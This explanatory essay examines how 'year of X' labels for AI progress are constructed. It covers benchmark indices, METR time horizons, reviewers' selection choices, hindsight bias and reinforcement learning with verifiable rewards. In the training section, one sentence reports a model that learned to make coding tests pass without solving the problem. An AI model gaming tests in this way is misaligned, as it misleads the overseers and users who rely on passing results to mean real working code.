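# How retrospective labels for periods of AI progress are constructed and tested

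## What a period label claims about AI progress

Writers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often sum up a period of progress as "the year of X". Such phrases are easy to coin, and it is often unclear what they assert. On 31 December 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published *2025*, his third annual review of the field, with one section headed "The year of 'reasoning'" and the next "The year of agents". He saw the two as linked, because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, proved most useful once they could operate other software, and that combination gave him working agents. The review has at least a dozen more "year of" headings, including one for $200-a-month subscriptions and one for pelicans riding bicycles.

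A *period label* is a short description of what was distinctive about AI in a stated year or span of years. If someone assigns it at or after the end of the period, as Willison did, it is a *retrospective label*. If they assign it before the period begins, it is an *advance label*, which is a forecast and can turn out wrong. An ordered list of period labels, such as language models, then reasoning models, then agents, is a *label sequence*. The items in this example are not evenly spaced in time. Willison, in *LLMs annual review*, calls 2023 the breakthrough year for large language models, and on his dating reasoning models and agents both fall in 2025, with nothing in 2024.

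### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A *language model* is a system that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the passage, and repeats the process until it has a whole answer. Developers build chatbots from language models. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, brought these models to a mass public and is the usual landmark, but the technology was older. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

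A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both released in September 2024, as the first reasoning models. Willison identifies the training method behind reasoning models as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts problems in mathematics or code, a program checks the results, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models trained this way spontaneously develop problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without the written steps, and they make a large difference to its results. On a mock version of the AIME, an American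 school mathematics competition, it scored 22% without them and 58% with a large allowance of them, according to Epoch AI.

An *agent* is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running a program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then proposes the next action, until it finishes or stops. Willison adopted nearly this definition in September 2025. He had avoided the word until then because everyone seemed to mean something slightly different by it. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which writes code, runs it, inspects the result and tries again. Anthropic released it in February 2025 and announced it only as the second item in the post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

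One announcement thus introduced both a reasoning model and an agent. Every reasoning model is a language model and every agent contains a language model, although the sequence "language models, reasoning models, agents" can suggest that each replaced the one before.

### Five claims in one phrase

"The year of X" can mean any of five things. Each needs its own *indicator*, the measured quantity used to check a label.

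| Claim | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Researchers worked on X | Papers, staff time, computing power |
| Developers released X | Release dates, number of developers with a product |
| X became capable | Test scores |
| People used X widely | Users, revenue |
| People discussed X widely | News coverage, searches |

People have to work on something before it can be released. Otherwise, the claims in a period label are largely independent, and for reasoning models they point to different years.

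By 2022 researchers at Google had shown that large language models solve more arithmetic problems when the examples in the prompt spell out the working. The technique used intermediate steps to prompt ordinary models, not yet to train new ones. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and Willison writes that every notable AI laboratory released at least one in 2025. Even a label based on release could therefore refer to 2024 or 2025, depending on whether it dates the first product or the spread across the industry.

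Capability is harder to date, because the date depends on the test and the pass mark. In Epoch AI's figures for the mock AIME, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 6%, o1-preview scored 31% a month later, and the full o1 scored 73% in December. With a pass mark of 50%, reasoning models became capable at the very end of 2024. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems, o1 scored 9%, and GPT-5, the best model in the same table, scored 27% in August 2025. Reasoning models had therefore still not reached the same pass mark on that test.

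The evidence about use is thinner. Willison recalls that early demonstrations showed the models solving logic puzzles and counting letters, neither of which he needed in his daily work. He reports benefiting from reasoning models that could search the web, and his example is GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which dates from August 2025 or later. He is one unusually keen developer, so his experience is better evidence of when the models became useful to him than of when they became widely used.

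Public attention had surged before that. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with freely downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value. Willison attributes the panic to investors' fear that AI "wasn't an American monopoly after all", so this episode was only partly about reasoning.

People who call 2024 the year of reasoning models and people who insist on 2025 may agree about all of these facts. The claims also don't always come true in the same order. Agents, for example, got publicity early. Willison remembers everyone talking about them throughout 2024, when he could find few or no examples that worked. At the start of 2025 he predicted that agents would not happen, and at the end of the year he judged himself half right. The all-purpose assistant of science fiction had not appeared, but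 systems that did useful work through several steps of tool use had. His verdict depended on the definition of "agent", and others still dispute whether 2025 deserves the label.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores can be evidence for or against the claim that X became capable. A statistician can also use them to look for a *breakpoint*, the date at which a fitted trend changes slope or level, and compare it with the label's date. A single test is poorly suited to this because models tend to reach the top of its scale within one to three years.

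Epoch AI built the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) to address that problem. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score per model (Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks). The method depends on models that have scores on more than one benchmark. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 1% on the mock AIME. Results like these show how much harder the mock AIME is. Later models have scores on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath, which places FrontierMath on the same scale. Such overlaps allow the index to compare a small model from 2023 with GPT-5 even if the two have no benchmark in common.

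The formula gives the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{performance}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b[C_m-D_b])$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from every score it has.

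Adding the same number to every *C* and every *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine a zero point. For a similar reason, they don't determine the size of the unit. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between these models, which date from June 2024 and August 2025 and scored 7% and 87% on the mock AIME. A ten-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Small gaps mean little, however, because the scores are uncertain (the 90% confidence interval for o1, for example, runs from 140.9 to 143.7) and every new batch of results can shift old scores slightly.

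The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score, and a specialised model can score low even if it is very good at its specialty.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A skilled person takes three seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run many times faster.

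METR had professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For the remainder the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma((\log h-\log t)\cdot\beta)$$

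In this formula, *t* is the length of the task, *β* governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The estimated horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Because this range is so wide, it is natural to measure growth in doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the horizon.

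The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The hours also assume a person who is new to the work, closer to a freelancer on the first day than to an experienced employee. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An agent's success can also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

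The figure is also imprecise for any one model. In a list of limitations published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors cites the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He has more confidence in the slope of the long-run trend than in any single point on it. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Requiring success 80% of the time shortens the horizon far more, by a factor of four to six in the original paper.

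### What neither measure covers

The ECI and the time horizon don't count users, revenue, releases or headlines, so they can't settle four of the five claims in the table. They also measure capability only partly. Both are weighted towards tasks with a definite score, and the time horizon is weighted towards software in particular. METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work.

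METR has begun to add tasks that call for judgment, which are another weak spot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's November 2026 update included much longer and more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the designs useful.

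One company's internal figures also look more modest than the benchmark hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In May 2026, METR was already warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that extrapolations of the METR trend badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The gap is real, but part of it may come from how the hours are measured, since OpenAI's staff know their own systems and can do more work in an hour than METR's newcomers.

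People who use period labels disagree about whether the labels mark real changes in AI or divide gradual development for convenience. They also disagree about whether even a sequence of labels that fits the past well helps predict what comes next.

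## How labels are chosen after the fact

Some of that disagreement comes from how people choose the labels. To sum up a year in a short phrase, a reviewer has to decide when the period starts and ends, which part of AI to look at, what to count as evidence and which event to build the story around. The reviewer then leaves out most of the other events. Few reviewers explain these choices, but readers can usually see them in the reviews.

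### Boundaries

The usual boundary is the calendar year, which has nothing to do with AI. Willison publishes his annual reviews on 31 December, while Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, publishes a yearly report each October. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) looks back from 9 October, so its 2025 began roughly in October 2024. It therefore includes OpenAI's December 2024 release of the full version of o1, which falls outside Willison's 2025.

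A reviewer can also move the boundary of a period to suit the account. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) starts its account of 2026 in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Willison describes both as incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible line", because coding agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use. He seems to have picked the event first and moved the start of the year to include it. Two months later, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) was organised around turning points instead of calendar years. Willison puts one in November 2025 and the next in June and July 2026, around Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.

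Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, based his labels on the gap between two of his books. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he contrasts the "era of chatbots", the subject of his early 2024 book, with the era of agents, which his new book covers. This contrast leaves out reasoning models, which were released between the two books. Historians of AI use even longer periods, such as the "AI winters", when funding and interest slumped for years.

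### The field of view

Benaich covers research, industry, politics and safety, and adds a survey of practitioners. In *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part One)*, Sebastian Raschka (2025), an independent researcher who writes about how to build language models, considered only research on language models, so even a major breakthrough in robotics could not have made his list. He picked one paper a month and called his criteria "admittedly subjective".

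Charlie Guo ranks news stories in his newsletter, *Artificial Ignorance*, so he also considers stock markets, hiring and lawsuits. For 2025, he ranks the question of whether AI is a financial bubble first, spending on infrastructure second and better models third (Artificial Ignorance, 2026).

Two articles that one reporter wrote for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* show how the label for a year can depend on what the writer examines. Shivam (2026) looked at products in an article headed *AI in 2026* and found a shift from chatbots to agents. In a second article, also headed *AI in 2026*, Shivam (2026) looked at companies and found them moving beyond their traditional businesses. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Apple turned to Google for the models behind its own AI features. The two articles don't contradict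 each other, but readers would come away with a different label for 2026 depending on which one they read.

### The indicator and the defining event

Reviewers often don't state which indicator they use. Shivam acknowledges that agents were not new in 2026 and bases the label mostly on product announcements from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) also associates the year with agents, but relies on technology executives, one of whom describes a move from experimentation to use. Product announcements and executives' impressions support different claims, even when the label is the same.

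*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts "AI building AI" first among its themes and cites Anthropic's internal index, on which the company's Claude models led 26% of its measured AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic was measuring itself, and its researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. Benaich also has a financial interest in some of what he reviews. He expects a "GPT-2 moment" in robotics and discloses that he sees this through his investments in companies such as Wayve.

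Test scores may not be a more neutral choice. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) no longer trusts them as indicators of performance, because developers tune their models to the tests. His example is Meta's Llama 4, which scored extremely well on established benchmarks but disappointed its users. He still treats a low score as informative, since a model that fails a basic benchmark is not a good one.

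Many reviewers consider DeepSeek's R1 the defining event of 2025. Raschka gives three reasons for its importance. Anyone could download it, yet it performed about as well as the best proprietary models. It also led people to lower their estimates of training costs from $50 million or $500 million to around $5 million for the final run of the underlying model, plus $294,000 to turn that model into R1. He is most interested in the third, that DeepSeek published a training method. OpenAI's o1 had come out months earlier, but OpenAI had not published its method, so someone who trains models has good reason to start the story with R1.

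Other writers weigh the same event differently. Guo thinks R1 changed the narrative more than any other release, yet he ranks DeepSeek tenth out of ten. In *2025 Year in Review* (Zvi, 2025), a month-by-month account, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls the "DeepSeek Moment" as an overreaction. He puts DeepSeek about eight months behind the leading American companies at the time and notes that its later models caused no comparable stir. Willison calls the release of Claude Code in February the most impactful event of the year. Treating R1 as the defining event leads fairly naturally to "the year of reasoning", while treating Claude Code as the defining event leads to "the year of agents".

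### Raschka's list and Danto's narrative sentences

In the same review Raschka compresses four years into four entries, which name what developers focused on in each year.

| Year | Entry | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RLHF and PPO | In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the language model trains on its ratings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that adjusts the language model, in deliberately limited steps. |
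| 2023 | LoRA fine-tuning | They trained an existing model on example answers. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they left its original weights alone and trained only a small addition to them. |
| 2024 | Mid-training | After general training on text, they added specialised stages with synthetic data, material from particular subjects or very long documents. |
| 2025 | RLVR and GRPO | They rewarded answers that a program can check. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts a problem several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average. |

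He goes on to add entries for 2026 and 2027, which are forecasts.

Raschka's list covers what was distinctive about each year, not what mattered most. He leaves out the scaling of models and of pre-training, the initial general training on text. Pre-training never appears because it is, in his words, "the required foundation for everything". He also dates entries by when they drew attention rather than when they were invented. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017, and LoRA dates from 2021. Raschka credits GRPO to the R1 paper of January 2025, but DeepSeek had already described it in February 2024, in a paper on its DeepSeekMath model.

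Even the group of people whose work he tracks changes from one entry to the next. LoRA appealed to developers with small budgets who wanted custom models. It trains two thin tables whose product replaces the full update of a large table of weights. For a square table with 4,096 rows and two factors of width 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The 2024 entry describes what "all major labs" did to their training pipelines, so the two entries are not successive stages in the work of one group.

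In an article he wrote in 2024, Raschka filed the techniques in his 2024 entry under pre-training because, he says, nobody had coined the term "mid-training" yet. (Microsoft used the term in its technical report on the Phi-4 model in December 2024, but it was not yet standard.) He finished his review of January to June 2024 in January 2025. Two of the six papers he chose for it were about LoRA, the method he later assigned to 2023. In discussing a third, he mentions that training pipelines had recently acquired several stages, which is roughly what he later made the theme of 2024. He also announced that the second half of the review would deal with synthetic data, so he had noticed the development but did not yet treat it as the year's theme.

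In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto explained why later descriptions can differ from anything a witness could have written. He uses the term *narrative sentence* for one that refers to two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. The standard example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagines an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything as it happens. Even the Chronicler could not have written this sentence in 1618, because it depends on how long the war lasted.

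Willison's statement that OpenAI "kicked off" the reasoning revolution in September 2024 is a sentence of this kind. A complete record of that month would include o1-preview, but not the later reasoning models from other companies that made it the start of a revolution. Mid-training is a weaker example, because someone in 2024 could have described the practice even though they lacked the word for it. But saying that mid-training distinguished 2024 also compares that year with the years around it, and nobody in 2024 knew what developers would focus on in 2025.

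Willison called 2024, "with hindsight", the year of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, after Llama 4 had disappointed him in April 2025. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024), written a year before that remark, had opened with other themes, such as the many models that had overtaken GPT-4 and the collapse in prices. The 2024 Llama models had not changed in the meantime, but their successors had made 2024 look like a peak.

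Narrative sentences can still be true. The Thirty Years War did begin in 1618. But a retrospective label can change while every fact about the labelled year stays the same, so even a well-informed reviewer can assign only a provisional label in December.

### Dropping the rival themes

Willison leaves little out. His 2025 review has 25 "year of" headings, counting variants such as "The year that Llama lost its way", and they cover different kinds of claims. The heading about models winning gold in academic competitions is about capability. The one about prompt-driven image editing is largely about use, since OpenAI's new image tool brought ChatGPT 100 million signups in a week. The one about slop is about public discussion, and his evidence is that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content, its word of the year. Other headings are about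 Willison himself, who built 110 small software tools and wrote more code on his phone than on his computer.

Willison also hedges one of his labels, "The (only?) year of MCP." MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to software tools. Companies adopted it rapidly in early 2025, but he suspects that coding agents will make it unnecessary because they can run commands directly. He concedes with the question mark that a later reviewer may see the year differently.

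Willison's list of 25 phrases for 2025 makes the selection less arbitrary, because readers can see the alternatives. It is also much less useful as a label, since anyone who wants a single phrase for the year still has to choose one of the 25, which Willison avoided doing.

The text under the headings in Raschka's review is similarly varied. He calls 2025 the year of reasoning, then writes that it was "also" the year of tool use and of inference-scaling (using more computation while a model answers). His word of the year is "benchmaxxing", the pursuit of high benchmark scores. He concludes that progress came from several independent improvements more than from any single breakthrough, but the four-line list names only RLVR and GRPO for 2025.

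Readers of a review can choose a different label from the same material. The web page for Benaich's 2025 report is headlined "The year reasoning got real". The page looks back on the October edition, so the headline may have been written later. Air Street Capital, his investment firm, also summarises the report by saying that reasoning defined the year. But the report, which has some 300 slides, also describes AI entering an industrial era of enormous data centres. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used that theme as its headline, on the grounds that the obstacles had shifted from technology to capital, politics and physics.

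### How far reviewers agree

One simple measure of agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that choose the same label. Suppose eight reviewers split 4, 3 and 1 across three labels. They form 28 pairs. The group of four contains 6 matching pairs and the group of three contains 3, so only 9 of the 28 pairs (32%) agree, even though half the reviewers chose the same label.

The table below lists ten reviews. One of them, *The GPT Era* (Artificial Ignorance, 2025), is Guo's talk on the history of the GPT models, and it divides recent years into "chapters". The reviews are examples, not a representative sample. All ten are in English, and several are by people who write for software developers.

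| Review | Written | Label | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | December 2023 | 2023: breakthrough year for language models | Developments in language models |
| Artificial Ignorance, *The GPT Era* | 2025 | 2023: explosive boom; 2024: maturation and competition | Distinct chapters in the story of recent years |
| Raschka | December 2025 | 2024: mid-training; 2025: RLVR and GRPO | Developers' focus, beyond scaling |
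| Benaich | October 2025, headline possibly later | 2025: the year reasoning got real | Key developments in AI |
| *The Year AI Went Industrial* | 2025 | 2025: start of AI's industrial age | Barriers to AI's economic potential |
| Willison | December 2025 | 2025: 25 labels, starting with reasoning | Trends of the past 12 months |
| Artificial Ignorance | January 2026 | 2025: the bubble question | Ranking of the top ten stories |
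| Shivam | Late 2026 | 2026: from chatbots to agents | Movement towards practical deployment |
| IT Brew | 2026 | 2026: agents | Impact on companies |
| Benaich | October 2026 | 2026: AI building AI, first of four themes | What deserves readers' attention |

Four of these reviews each have one leading label for 2025. Raschka and Benaich both chose reasoning, if RLVR counts as the same thing, while one of the others chose industry and the other chose the bubble, so one of the six pairs agrees (17%). Including Willison's review raises or lowers that figure, depending on how his label is identified. If his opening heading counts as his label, he chose reasoning and 3 of 10 pairs agree. If his label comes from the event he considers most impactful, he chose agents and only 1 of 10 pairs agrees. For 2026, the two news articles share a label and Benaich has a different one, so one of three pairs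 agrees.

With so few reviews, a single judgment about wording can change the percentages a lot. If "breakthrough year" and "explosive boom" count as the same label for 2023, agreement for that year is 100%, and otherwise it is 0%. Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in what each review covers. Guo reports that reasoning models got dramatically better in 2025, so he and Raschka differ about what a review should cover but hardly at all about the models.

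The reviewers did not work independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. On 19 December, Willison (2025) posted Karpathy's account of RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025, and he quoted Karpathy again in his own review twelve days later. The DeepLearning.AI article is based on Benaich's report. A label may spread because it is accurate, or because people who write year-end reviews read each other's work.

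### The evidence on hindsight

Knowing how things turned out can also distort a reviewer's judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 by giving people short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing about the result, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. On average, people who knew no result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and knowing it still raised their estimates.

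People also misremember their own forecasts. In another 1975 study, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, most remembered higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened.

These experiments measured judgements of probability, and a period label is a judgement of importance, so the results apply only indirectly. They are still a reason to be suspicious when a sequence such as language models, reasoning models and agents looks inevitable in retrospect. Dated predictions offer some protection against this bias. Willison could admit that he had been half wrong about agents because he had made a prediction at the start of 2025. In January 2026 he predicted that it would become undeniable that language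 models write good code. By September he thought this had come true and called his predictions for the year "pretty unambitious". They may have been unambitious, or they may have seemed so only because he knew the outcome, which is the effect Fischhoff found.

Contemporaries, by contrast, must judge importance before they know what follows. In "Predicting history" (2019), Joseph Risi and colleagues studied this problem using nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, partly as a test of Danto's argument. They used markings such as urgency and secrecy to estimate how important officials had considered each cable at the time. They then compared these estimates with the later choices of historians, who had picked about 0.1% of the cables for the official record of American foreign policy. The officials' judgments only weakly predicted the historians' choices. Machine-learning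 models that also used the cables' text did better, but they still flagged many cables that historians had passed over and missed many that historians had chosen.

Important cables are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Historians chose roughly 2,000 cables as important, so a reader who wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise about ten false alarms for every important one. Reviewers of AI have an easier task because they choose among a few dozen well-known developments. The historians' selection is also a judgement, not a direct measurement of importance.

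Both kinds of error nevertheless turn up in the reviews of 2025. If Zvi is right, the reaction to DeepSeek in January was a false alarm, at least as a sign that China had caught up. Claude Opus 4.5 looks more like a miss. In December 2025 Willison wrote that he had grown confident enough in it to attempt complex projects from his phone, but he didn't give it any of the 25 headings in his review. Opus 4.5 had been out for five weeks by then, compared with eleven months for DeepSeek's R1. A year after Opus 4.5's release, he called it "a consequential model" and counted it among the turning points in what coding agents could do.

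## The case that labels mark real changes

People who believe that period labels mark real changes point mostly to 2025. They argue that developers adopted a new way of training language models that year, and that agents became dependable enough for daily work near the end of it. They also defend labels as a useful summary for newcomers to the field. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) makes the argument about training most fully. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, lists six "paradigm changes" that he found notable and mildly surprising, starting with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

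### A new stage of training

At the start of 2025, according to Karpathy, every laboratory used much the same three-stage recipe. Pre-training came first, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then RLHF. During 2025 RLVR became a fourth major stage. One round of it goes roughly like this:

1. The training software gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer or a coding task with a set of tests.
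2. The model writes several attempts, each with intermediate steps and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each word fragment partly at random.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores the intermediate steps.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

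Developers repeat this over a large number of problems. In GRPO, this formula sets the size of the adjustment for attempt *i* from the rewards *r* of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so only problems it solves sometimes are useful. Raschka lists several of the year's refinements to GRPO, including filtering out groups with identical rewards and skipping the division by the standard deviation. With some of these changes, he no longer had to restart training runs ruined by bad updates.

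No one shows the model how to reason in any of these four steps. Karpathy thinks this matters because people don't know what the best intermediate steps for a language model look like, so the model has to find out what works by trial. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 demonstrates this with R1-Zero, a version trained without first being given worked examples to imitate. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, counting a single attempt at each problem.

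RLVR also changed what developers could usefully spend money on. The older methods need written answers or preference ratings, which Raschka describes as an expensive bottleneck, whereas a program can check millions of answers cheaply. Karpathy adds that developers can run RLVR for much longer than the older fine-tuning stages because its rewards are objective and "non-gameable". "Non-gameable" is too strong, since in March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model in training that had learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. But a program that checks answers is much harder to fool than a model that imitates people's preferences.

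Karpathy claims that RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that it took up computing power laboratories had intended for pre-training. Models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs grew much longer, and he attributes most of the year's capability gains to these longer runs. If he is right, "the year of RLVR" describes a real shift in where the industry put its resources.

Karpathy gives no figures, and the leading companies don't publish theirs. DeepSeek's costs provide a partial check, because turning its underlying model into R1 accounted for only about a twentieth of what it spent on the final training runs. That small share fits Karpathy's view that the new stage still had a lot of room to grow in January 2025, but it doesn't show how much other companies expanded it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is evidence about the older approach of training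 larger models. Raschka recalls rumours that it was much larger than GPT-4 and a general view that the improvement didn't justify the extra training.

### More computation for each answer

Reasoning models also benefit from computation after training. A language model does roughly a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. To give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it has to do all the work before writing the first digit. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add those results to get 1,692. Writing out more steps therefore adds computation and gives the model a chance to correct mistakes.

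Another way to use more computation is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 64 answers per problem, and so 64 times the computation, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. This works when the model's wrong answers differ from one another, so it doesn't help with a problem on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

Karpathy calls the length of a model's reasoning "a whole new knob" for controlling capability. Raschka disagrees that it was new, since people had already been spending extra computation on answers from ordinary language models. They can both be right, because RLVR trained models to make good use of the extra computation. The returns diminish, however. When OpenAI announced o1, it plotted accuracy against computation, with computation on a logarithmic scale, and the points rose in roughly a straight line. Each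 further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the computation again.

By late 2025 many companies let their customers choose how much reasoning to pay for. In November, as Willison noted at the time, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a reasoning setting of "none" and made it the default for developers, because some applications need a fast answer more than a careful one. With reasoning switched on, the model was meant to reason less on easy questions.

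### The spread of reasoning models

OpenAI was the only company with reasoning models for just a few months after it released o1-preview in September 2024. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, although Zvi Mowshowitz says almost no one knew or cared. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 with a free app that showed the model's reasoning, which most people had never seen before. Mowshowitz took R1 as proof that the "secret sauce" was not very hard to copy.

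In February, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 with a thinking mode. The xAI team had started from scratch about a year earlier. Karpathy tried the model for about two hours, and Willison quoted his verdict that it was around the level of o1-pro, part of OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription, and slightly better than R1 and Google's model. Six days after that verdict, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, becoming the fifth developer in under six months to release a reasoning model. Almost every other major developer released one later in 2025.

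Rapid imitation is fairly good evidence that developers thought the method worked, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also copy fashions. Willison suspects that some companies adopted MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, mainly because they were under pressure to have an AI strategy. There is more direct evidence for reasoning. Turning on the written steps more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the mock AIME. Both tests used the same model, so the difference can't come from a larger model or better data.

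### Willison's November 2025 change

A label can also mark the point when something starts to work. Willison's example is the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. On 4 January, Willison (2026) was already calling it an inflection point, although he considered the model improvements incremental. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), he connects this threshold to the change in training. He explains that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 using RLVR to improve the code their models wrote, particularly inside their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and that the results became apparent in November.

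For Willison, the difference was whether using an agent saved time. Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. With the new model, Claude Code's default result was generally right.

How incremental the November models were depends on the test. The differences look small on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, scored 77.2%. Among the November models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9% and Opus 4.5 80.9%, according to their developers. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% and Codex-Max 58.1%, according to OpenAI figures that Willison reported when Codex-Max came out.

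Other programmers noticed a change at about the same time. The writer and programmer Paul Ford, in a *New York Times* article that Willison quotes, says that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, was frustrated to find that Opus 4.5 and its successors kept completing tasks he had chosen to make them fail. The developer Nolan Lawson, another former sceptic, says in *AI tribalism* (2026) that a year earlier he had thought of language models as amusing toys, and that Claude Code now wrote about 90% of his code. In May 2026 the software author Martin Fowler added an entry on the change to his website under the name "November Inflection".

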